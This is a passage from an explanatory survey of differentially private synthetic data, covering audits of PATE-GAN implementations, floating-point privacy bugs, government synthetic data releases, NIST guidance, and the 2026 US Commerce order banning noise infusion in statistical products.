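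Some errors are too small for such audits to detect. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) explains one that comes from floating point, the limited-precision format in which computers store most numbers, and affects even the basic Laplace mechanism. As an exaggerated example, suppose a program could draw only four noise values: −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. A true count of 10 would give 8.7, 9.6, 10.4 or 11.3, and a true count of 11 would give 9.7, 10.6, 11.4 or 12.3. The two lists have no number in common, so anyone who sees the noisy count can tell whether the true count is 10 or 11.

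Real programs have billions of possible noise values with tiny gaps between them, but some outputs still rule out the neighbouring table. Ilya Mironov, who discovered the problem, showed that an attacker could use it to reconstruct data, and all four general-purpose DP libraries tested at the time were vulnerable. Annamalai and colleagues mention that an earlier tool, Delta-Siege, found floating-point errors of this kind in an implementation of MST. Their own attacks on MST used the size of the errors in the counts, so they would miss a difference in the last few digits.

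Susag and Hsu built a program, FPLinko, that can prove that code has no such errors. It computes the exact probability of every number the code can output, then checks the definition of DP for all neighbouring inputs. If the code violates the definition, FPLinko produces an example of the violation. It reproduced Mironov's attack on the Laplace mechanism. It also proved that his replacement, the snapping mechanism, satisfies ε-DP as coded, which a statistical audit could not have proved.

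The proof covers only one noisy step, in a version that uses 16-bit numbers. Most software uses 64-bit numbers, which create far more cases to check. A generator such as AIM combines many noisy steps with a large amount of other code, and nobody has yet verified a complete generator in this way.

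## A case study of one method: six implementations of PATE-GAN

*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev and colleagues, TMLR, 2025) examines six public implementations of PATE-GAN, checking both the method's published accuracy and its claimed privacy. Most audits compare implementations of several different generators.

PATE-GAN is widely used. By February 2025 the 2019 paper *PATE-GAN* had more than 800 citations, and two of the libraries that include the method each averaged over 4,500 downloads a month. In several benchmarks, it had been among the best private generators for training classifiers, especially on tables with many columns. Stadler and colleagues and van Breugel and colleagues had both found leaks in PATE-GAN implementations, but neither group had looked for the cause.

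Some of the method's authors wrote three of the six implementations: the code released with the paper in 2019, a new version from 2021, and the version in the Synthcity library. The other three come from the Alan Turing Institute, the company Borealis AI, and SmartNoise.

In PATE-GAN, each teacher learns from its own group of real records, and a student learns only from the teachers' noisy votes. The 2019 code and the Turing version instead train one discriminator on all the records for a fixed number of rounds, and they do not track the privacy budget. The Borealis and SmartNoise versions follow the paper most closely.

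### Trying to reproduce the published scores

The researchers used the four public datasets from the original evaluation, which cover credit card fraud, cervical cancer, spoken letters of the alphabet, and brain activity during epileptic seizures. They trained 12 kinds of classifier on synthetic data generated at ε = 1 and tested the classifiers on real records. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

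| Data source | Credit card fraud | Cervical cancer | Spoken letters | Seizures | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published PATE-GAN scores | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.77 | |
| 2019 code | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 2021 code | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 51% |
| Synthcity | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 34% |
| Turing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 77% |
| Borealis | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 28% |
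| SmartNoise | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 27% |
| Real records | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | |

The shortfall is a share of the published score's margin over 0.5. The scores are also higher than a hospital could expect from publishing one synthetic table, because the researchers followed the evaluation in the 2021 code, which meant generating 25 synthetic datasets and keeping each classifier's best result.

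The worst failures were on the credit card data, where only 492 of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. Part of the gap from the published result comes from the test. Classifiers trained on the real records scored only 0.82, compared with 0.94 in the original paper, which split and scaled the data differently. SmartNoise kept 74% of the real-data classifiers' margin over random guessing, while the published result kept 84% of the margin in its own test.

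A larger privacy budget (ε) did not reliably improve performance. On the seizure data, Synthcity was the only one of the versions with teachers to keep improving as ε rose. Borealis and SmartNoise did best at ε = 1, and the 2021 code's performance fell towards that of random guessing at higher values.

Synthcity's default settings suggest that PATE-GAN struggles partly because the teachers' votes are too noisy. Synthcity's documentation lists ten teachers and a λ of 0.001, which in this program adds noise of scale 1,000 to the votes. Even if all ten teachers agree, the student receives the right label only 50.25% of the time.

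The original paper also said that PATE-GAN always beats DPGAN. The six implementations beat the DPGAN scores in that paper in only 13 of 24 comparisons. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* still repeated the original claim in June 2025.

### What the label counts suggest

The 2019 code requires the user to state how many synthetic rows should have each label, and the original evaluation used the exact counts from the training data. Releasing exact counts breaks the DP guarantee, so Ganev and colleagues did not use them in their main tests.

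When they supplied the counts, the program's score on the credit card data rose from 0.50 to 0.88, and its average shortfall shrank from about 25% to about 3%. They conclude that this effectively reproduces the published performance.

The published scores may therefore have come from a program that used exact label counts and had no teachers or votes. If so, they do not show what PATE-GAN can achieve at ε = 1. The evidence is circumstantial, because a close match in scores can't establish which program produced the original results.

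The fall from 25% to 3% also overstates the overall effect. The reported averages match a calculation that divides shortfalls by the published score's margin over 0.5 but divides gains by the whole published score, which shrinks the 2019 code's large gain on spoken letters. If both are divided by the margin, the code's average is 3% above the published scores without the counts and 5% above with them. The counts helped mainly on the credit card data, and they lowered the score on spoken letters from 0.83 to 0.69.

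Differentially private counts would probably have worked nearly as well. The training set contains 80% of the transactions, and about 390 of those are fraudulent. Using an ε of 0.1 for the counts, under add/remove adjacency, would change that number by about 10 on average.

### Attacking all six programs

The audit used two black-box attacks at a claimed ε of 1. For each program and each attack, the researchers trained 1,000 models with the target's record and 1,000 without it, for a total of 24,000.

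The first attack used a table designed to expose the target as much as possible. It held four records with zeros in all three columns, and the target had ones in all three. Only eight different rows are possible, so the attacker counted how often each appeared in the synthetic data.

The second used the cervical cancer data, an ordinary medical table of 858 patients. As in the 2024 audit, the researchers used short trial attacks to choose the target, this time from the 64 patients least like the others. The attacker used the same simple column summaries as Stadler and colleagues.

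Both attacks revealed leakage well above the claimed ε for all six programs. With 400 test runs on each side, the audit could not measure an ε above about 4.7, so the true leakage may be higher. The result for the cervical cancer data is more worrying because the attack needed neither an artificial table nor access to the model.

However, the attacks do not show which error caused each leak. Four of the programs read column ranges from the real data, and that error alone could reveal the target in either attack. To find specific errors, the researchers had to read the code and track what each program did during training.

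### The 19 violations

They found 19 privacy violations of seven types:

| Violation | Programs |
|---|---|
| Has no teachers or privacy accountant | 2019 code, Turing |
| Does not give each teacher separate records | 2019 code, 2021 code, Synthcity, Turing |
| Miscalculates the privacy loss | Synthcity, Borealis, SmartNoise |
| Reads column ranges from the real data | 2019 code, 2021 code, Synthcity, Borealis |
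| Adds the wrong noise | 2019 code, 2021 code, Turing |
| Miscalculates δ when setting the noise | 2019 code, Turing |
| Uses exact label counts | 2019 code |

They also found five bugs that affect data quality rather than privacy. For example, the Turing version rounds down the values in every whole-number column.

A small bug in the 2021 code makes every teacher train on the same group of records. The code correctly divides the records into groups, using a loop with a counter called `i`. A later loop trains the teachers and should give teacher `i` group `i`, but it never updates `i`. The counter still has its final value from the first loop, so every teacher gets the last group and the other records go unused. *Issues with Existing Repositories*, a web page about errors in private generators, traces the same bug to specific lines of the code.

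With ten teachers, a patient in the last group can now change all ten votes instead of one. The accountant makes this worse because it records less privacy loss when the teachers agree, and teachers trained on the same records agree. The program therefore records almost no privacy loss when its protection has failed. At the default λ of 1, a vote of 10 to 0 adds about 0.0017 to the accountant's first total, whereas it would add 4 if the accountant did not take the votes into account.

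The 2021 code also adds noise of scale λ where its accounting requires 1/λ. The researchers ran it with λ = 0.001 because the default used up the privacy budget within a few rounds. At that setting the noise has a scale of 0.001 instead of 1,000, far too small to change a whole-number vote count.

Some errors involve a single symbol. The 2019 code uses `^` to raise a number to a power when calculating δ, but in Python `^` compares the binary digits of two numbers, so `2 ^ 3` gives 1 instead of 8. In the same calculation, the Turing version multiplies where it should divide.

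An indexing error in Synthcity's privacy accountant makes it severely underestimate ε, so training continues after the real privacy budget has run out. The accountants in Borealis and SmartNoise leave out a logarithm. Ganev and colleagues report that this makes both greatly overestimate ε, with totals about six times that of the 2021 code after 1,000 rounds.

An overestimate should make training stop too early, which harms accuracy but not privacy. Yet both attacks found a large leak in SmartNoise, whose only listed violation is the missing logarithm. The 19 listed violations therefore do not fully explain the audit's results. Ganev and colleagues suspect that gaps between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of PATE are the cause, but they leave the question open.

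*Issues with Existing Repositories* adds a problem that is not among the 19. The 2021 code keeps training while its estimated ε is below the target, so it stops only after ε has reached or passed it. The pseudocode for PATE-GAN has the same loop. AIM avoids this by checking before each round that enough of the privacy budget remains.

### What has happened since

In June 2024 Ganev and colleagues reported the violations to the developers of all six programs, with the exact lines of code and possible fixes. They emailed the developers of the 2019 and Turing versions and opened 11 GitHub issues for the other four. By February 2025 the developers had fixed none of the bugs.

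As far as is known, nobody has since published a fix or a reply disputing the findings. Synthcity's undated documentation lists PATE-GAN with a default ε of 1 and does not mention the violations. It also says that the synthetic table has as many rows as the real one by default, although the add/remove definition treats that number as private.

Ponomareva and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the complexity of PATE-GAN programs leads to bugs that weaken or invalidate their privacy guarantees.

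*PATE-TabTransGAN* (Youssef and Woźniak, 2026), a newer version of the method, replaces the student with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The paper does not cite the 2025 study, but its algorithm does give each teacher separate records. It also uses Gaussian noise and a new accountant, because the original accountant is unstable when votes are close.

The new accountant also needs checking. Its formula has the same form as PATE-GAN's for Laplace noise, with 2/σ² in place of 2λ. The Laplace version relies on a fixed limit on how much one vote can change the probability of a label. With Gaussian noise, one vote can exceed the corresponding limit when the majority is large. Like PATE-GAN, the algorithm keeps training until its estimated ε reaches or passes the target, and reports that estimate without adding noise.

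Youssef and Woźniak copied their PATE-GAN scores from a 2022 paper on DP-CTGAN instead of running the method themselves. One of these scores is an AUC of 0.50 on Adult, where their own method scored 0.65. They credit the transformer for this improvement, but they also changed the generator and the accountant, and they don't say which PATE-GAN implementation produced the older score.

Copying scores caused a problem on another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. On Adult, the new method scored 0.40 and the copied baselines scored about 0.75. The earlier paper had apparently treated low earners as the group to detect, so guessing would score about 0.76. When Youssef and Woźniak made the same choice, their score rose to 0.80.

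### How far the findings apply to other methods

PATE-GAN is not a typical private generator. Earlier attacks had exposed weaknesses in it, and it has more parts that can go wrong than a method based on noisy counts, such as MST. MST has no teacher models whose training data must be kept separate, and no privacy accountant that depends on teachers' votes.

The six programs are also less independent than they seem. Borealis and SmartNoise have the same missing logarithm and identical accountant totals. The Turing version has the same batch size and network layers as the 2019 code, and neither has teachers. Developers probably reused code, which would spread one person's mistake to several programs. The total of 19 also counts some faults twice, since a program without teachers necessarily fails to give each teacher separate records.

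Other errors are not specific to PATE-GAN. Four of the six programs leaked metadata, the same number as in the 2024 audit of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. Slips like the unchanged `i` also occur in much simpler software. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* found that a SmartNoise function for calculating covariances limits extreme values in the data but then uses the original data. In the Diffprivlib library, a linear regression uses a column's lower limit twice instead of using the lower and upper limits.

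That paper did not test PATE-GAN, but its results varied even within a single library, Synthcity, whose AIM implementation passed while its PrivBayes implementation failed. A hospital therefore has to check the particular program it plans to use.

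## Releases by governments and other organisations

Several public bodies have released private synthetic data about real people despite the problems with software and utility. In the best-known cases, the generator worked from noisy counts. None of the releases described here used a GAN.

In December 2022 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, and Microsoft published the Global Victim-Perpetrator Synthetic Dataset. It is based on the case records of about 17,000 victims of human trafficking, who described about 37,000 perpetrators. Microsoft's generator counts short combinations of values, adds noise to the counts and builds artificial records that match the noisy counts. The privacy guarantee applies to each victim, with an ε of 12 and a δ of 0.0000058, which is about a tenth of 1/17,000.

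Israel's Ministry of Health released synthetic records of the country's 2014 live births in February 2024. Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, who designed the release with the ministry, used PrivBayes and proved an ε of 9.98 for the whole process, including choosing the settings and testing the result against acceptance criteria. These tests use some of the privacy budget because they compare the synthetic rows with the real ones. Hod and Canetti relied on a theorem by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar, which shows that a program can train a random number of candidates and publish the best one with about three times the privacy loss of a single run. Without the theorem, they would have had to count the loss from every candidate tried.

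The UK's Office for National Statistics used MST to synthesise census records linked to death records. If each person has a single row in the linked data, a row-level guarantee covers that person's data from both sources.

The largest example is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau added noise to counts, built artificial person records that fitted the noisy counts, and computed the published redistricting tables from those records. The stated ε was 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing, with a δ of 10^−10. The Bureau later published the noisy counts, so researchers can allow for the noise in their calculations.

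Others are still testing the idea. Knexus' *Evaluation of Noise Infusion for Large-Scale Demographic Sample Survey* (2025) explored DP and synthetic data as additions to the existing protection of a US survey's public file. The evaluation describes DP as aiming to eliminate the risk of re-identification through linked data, but a guarantee with a positive ε cannot ensure this.

### What a completed release is evidence of

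These cases show that ordinary public bodies can produce differentially private synthetic data and get approval to publish it. The Israeli release also shows that much of the work is in agreeing on criteria with officials and accounting for every test, rather than in the generator itself.

A released synthetic dataset may leak information even if nobody is known to have attacked it successfully. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected the census mainly by swapping, which exchanges details between records at random. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau then found it fairly easy to reconstruct individual records from the published statistics. Two decades of accepted releases had not revealed this weakness.

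### Checking a release for a particular use

A data owner also needs to know whether the synthetic data are good enough for their purpose. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proposes a check that the owner cannot adjust after seeing the results. Before opening a protected sample of real records, the owner commits to the synthetic files, the analyses and the largest acceptable error for each analysis. The audit trains each analysis once on real data and once on synthetic data, and compares the two versions on the protected sample. One deliberately bad file must fail, to show that the audit can detect a problem.

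The check needs many records. Suppose a hospital compares three synthetic files on five analyses, with errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance that any of the audit's limits is wrong. By Opoku and Banahene's formula, it needs about 20,500 audit records to be sure of passing a file whose true error is 0.05 below the tolerance. With fewer records, the audit may fail a file that is within the tolerance.

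In the main tests, neural and other learned generators with default settings and 4,000 training rows passed the checks in one of 18 fits in the first round and on none of the 12 tables in the second. A simpler statistical model passed every check, but by margins so small that the result depended on how the tolerance was rounded.

Opoku and Banahene show that someone who can query the audit without limit can reconstruct the protected sample, sometimes with about half as many queries as there are records. An owner who publishes exact audit results alongside DP synthetic data therefore cannot claim that the stated ε covers the whole release. Israel's ministry avoided this problem by including noisy versions of its tests in the guarantee.

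### Choices that a proof leaves open

*Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci, 2025) argues that companies want a simple way to comply with privacy rules but have to decide case by case what data to cover, which units to protect and how far the protection should extend. Each choice changes what DP means in practice.

The value of ε is the most visible of these choices. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, objects that Census Bureau staff long presented it as a technical matter when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. Desfontaines says the Bureau chose its 2020 settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of privacy, not because they gave a very strong privacy guarantee.

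Comparing releases by ε alone can mislead. The Israeli release's ε of 9.98 lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of about 21,600, so by itself it rules out almost no attack. The census has a larger ε, 17.14, but this comes from Gaussian noise with a ρ of 2.56, or a μ of about 2.3. At that μ, an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-members can identify at most about 73% of members. The proved limit is therefore tighter for the census, although a finer analysis of PrivBayes might improve the Israeli one.

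Who gets the stated protection depends on the unit of privacy. IOM's guarantee of ε = 12 covers each victim, but several victims may describe the same perpetrator. If five do, the ε for facts about that perpetrator could be as high as 60. Choosing victims as the unit may be reasonable for a dataset meant to help them, but a reader who sees only "ε = 12" would not know that perpetrators may get weaker protection. Similarly, a mother with two births in the same year would have two records in a table of births, so a guarantee for each birth would protect her only at twice the stated ε.

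A data owner can fix this by capping each person's records or merging them into one row. Capping loses information about repeat events, and merging creates columns that are harder to model.

Privacy loss adds up across releases. If the hospital publishes a new synthetic table every year and the same patients remain in its records, five releases at an ε of 2 have a total ε of 10 when the ε values are added. If each release uses Gaussian noise and the hospital adds the ρ values instead, the total ε is about 4.7 at a δ of 0.00001. The hospital has to decide in advance how many years its privacy budget must last. Annual tables of new patients use less of the budget, since each person enters only one of them.

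Without DP, updating a synthetic dataset can directly reveal a person's data. IOM and Microsoft's first synthetic dataset, from 2021, relied on leaving out combinations of values shared by too few people. Suppose the minimum is ten and a combination that was missing last year appears after one new case is added. Anyone who knows which case was added learns that it has those values. With DP, noise could also have caused the change, so they could not be sure.

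The owner also needs to know which releases used which records. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend lineage tracking, a record of how DP synthetic data were made and where people use them, to ensure compliance and make results reproducible. Tracking also lets a hospital find and withdraw data after someone discovers a bug in the generator.

### What NIST asks of a DP claim

NIST published its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) in 2025. They are for organisations, such as a hospital buying synthetic data software, that have to judge someone else's claim of differential privacy.

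The guidelines arrange the questions as a pyramid. The top covers ε and the unit of privacy, which determine how strong the guarantee is and whom it protects. The middle covers whether the algorithm and its code are correct, how useful the results are and whether they are biased against some groups. The base covers data collection, security, access control and whom people must trust with their raw records. A weakness at one level undermines everything above it, so even a perfect proof gives little protection if a thief can copy the original table from the hospital's server.

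NIST favours guarantees that cover everything one person contributes, rather than single events. It does not set one ε for all uses. A hospital could use the pyramid in NIST's guidelines to reject a claim that gives only an ε, but it would still need evidence about the particular program, since the guidelines don't certify software.

### The order against noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, barred its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis from using the noise on which DP depends. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines "noise infusion" as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries, and forbids it in any statistical product. The bureaus must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding numbers, merging groups or giving ranges. They may withhold figures (suppression)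 only as a last resort.

The order says that the department's primary objective is accurate and objective information. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its products, but did not respond when asked for examples, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

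Bureau officials also said at a public panel in August that noise is difficult to explain to users. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the officials supported their reasons with anecdotes but no robust research.

The complaint about trust has some basis. Users can see that a figure is rounded, and a count rounded to the nearest ten is never off by more than 5. Noise has no such limit, and it can add nonexistent residents to a village's count. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who opposes the order, concedes that DP can produce absurd-sounding results and that its supporters could explain it better.

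The claim about accuracy is weaker. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 on average, while Laplace noise at an ε of 0.5 changes it by 2. Rounding also gives no DP guarantee. If a count rises from 14 to 15, the published figure jumps from 10 to 20, so someone who knows about the other 14 people can tell that the fifteenth is there. APDU, an association of data users, concludes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order will mean less privacy, less usable data or both.

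### The objections of Dwork and others

*An American privacy emergency*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog by Dwork and six co-signatories, shows how coarsened figures can combine to reveal exact ones. The co-signatories include Salil Vadhan and John Abowd, who led the adoption of DP at the Bureau when he was its chief scientist.

Their example is a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The Bureau avoids publishing the staff of any single firm and gives only totals. With made-up staff numbers, the totals might be:

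| Published total | Firms it combines | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Beer businesses in North Bend | North brewery, north bottler | 17 |
| Beer businesses in South Bend | South brewery, south bottler | 27 |
| Breweries in the county | North brewery, south brewery | 32 |
| Bottlers in the county | North bottler, south bottler | 12 |
| Publicly owned firms | North brewery, south bottler | 19 |

Adding the totals for breweries and publicly owned firms counts the north brewery twice and the two southern firms once each. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves twice the north brewery's staff, 32 + 19 − 27 = 24, so that brewery has 12 employees. Subtraction then gives the staff of the other three firms, even though each total covered two firms. Adding noise to the totals would prevent an exact solution.

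The example proves that coarsening each table separately is unsafe, but not that the order makes safe publication impossible. If the Bureau withheld the total for publicly owned firms, the other four totals would show only that the north brewery has between 5 and 17 employees. But users would lose that table, and the Bureau would have to check every combination of tables for similar problems, which is far harder with millions of census tables than in a county with four firms.

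Dwork and her co-signatories also say that political interest drove the order and that it bypassed legally required procedures. They cite a think tank's complaint that DP makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Even critics of the order disagree about the procedural claim. Jarosz and colleagues write that such internal orders are not subject to the usual notice and comment period, although many in the panel's audience thought an order was the wrong way to make so large a change. Jae June Lee signed both posts, so they are not fully independent.

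Abowd and Dwork are defending methods they helped create, but they are not the only source for the loss of detail about small places. The Bureau says that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail for small areas and groups, where the risks are highest. Beth Jarosz told NPR that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people.

### What the order means for synthetic data

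The order does not mention synthetic data, but the Census Bureau counts it as noise infusion. Hart explains that the bureau's detailed policy, DS025, allows staff to use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, run simulations or model small areas, but not as the final protection for a published product. For example, staff may not replace sensitive answers in the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey, with artificial ones.

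An official table generated with MST or AIM would therefore break the rule at any ε. A table from a generator without DP would also break it, because the Bureau's interpretation covers synthetic data in general.

The Bureau still permits random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, though rounding needs approval for each product and is not available for the 2030 census. Suppose a program rounds counts to multiples of five, choosing the direction at random so that the expected result equals the true count. It always publishes a count of 10 as 10, but publishes a count of 11 as 15 with probability 0.2. A published 15 therefore rules out a true count of 10, so δ must be at least 0.2 at any ε. The rule allows this kind of rounding even though it has no useful DP guarantee, while banning methods that do have one.

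Outside researchers can still use synthetic data to write programs for confidential records. With the Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta, based on a survey of income and benefits, they develop code on artificial records. Staff then run it on the real ones and review the output before releasing it. Hart reports that DS025 still allows synthetic data for developing code in this way. The final results are accurate, but every request takes staff time and the confidential data remain in use.

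The order does not bind hospitals, universities or other agencies, and it does not cover data already published or research papers that carry a disclaimer. OnTheMap, which has used DP for commuting patterns since 2008, is one of a group of employment products that will keep using noise for now. About a dozen states require noise in their agreements to share unemployment insurance records, and Hart reports that the Bureau is treating the group as a single product until those agreements change.

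### Where the order stands

The first visible effect was a delay to the 2025 ACS estimates. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no release date for them because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a month later to postpone the new rule. In October the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the estimates for the 29th, covering areas with at least 65,000 people, with a smaller set of figures for areas with at least 20,000.

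As far as is known, the department has not withdrawn or amended the order. The ACS will change gradually because its five-year files combine data from different years. The 2029 file will be the first made entirely under the new rule.

The 2030 census is a harder case. Before the order, a Bureau working group had compared ten methods, including synthetic data. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the group agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee best suited total population counts. Bureau officials now say that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no counts of people of voting age, and block-level figures for only some areas.

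The Bureau says that its duty of confidentiality has not changed and that it will assess the risk of each product separately. It has not yet said what will replace the formal accounting of privacy loss. It plans to publish a demonstration dataset in mid-2027, which will let outside researchers compare the proposed protection with a simulated unprotected file. A later administration could revoke the order before the census.
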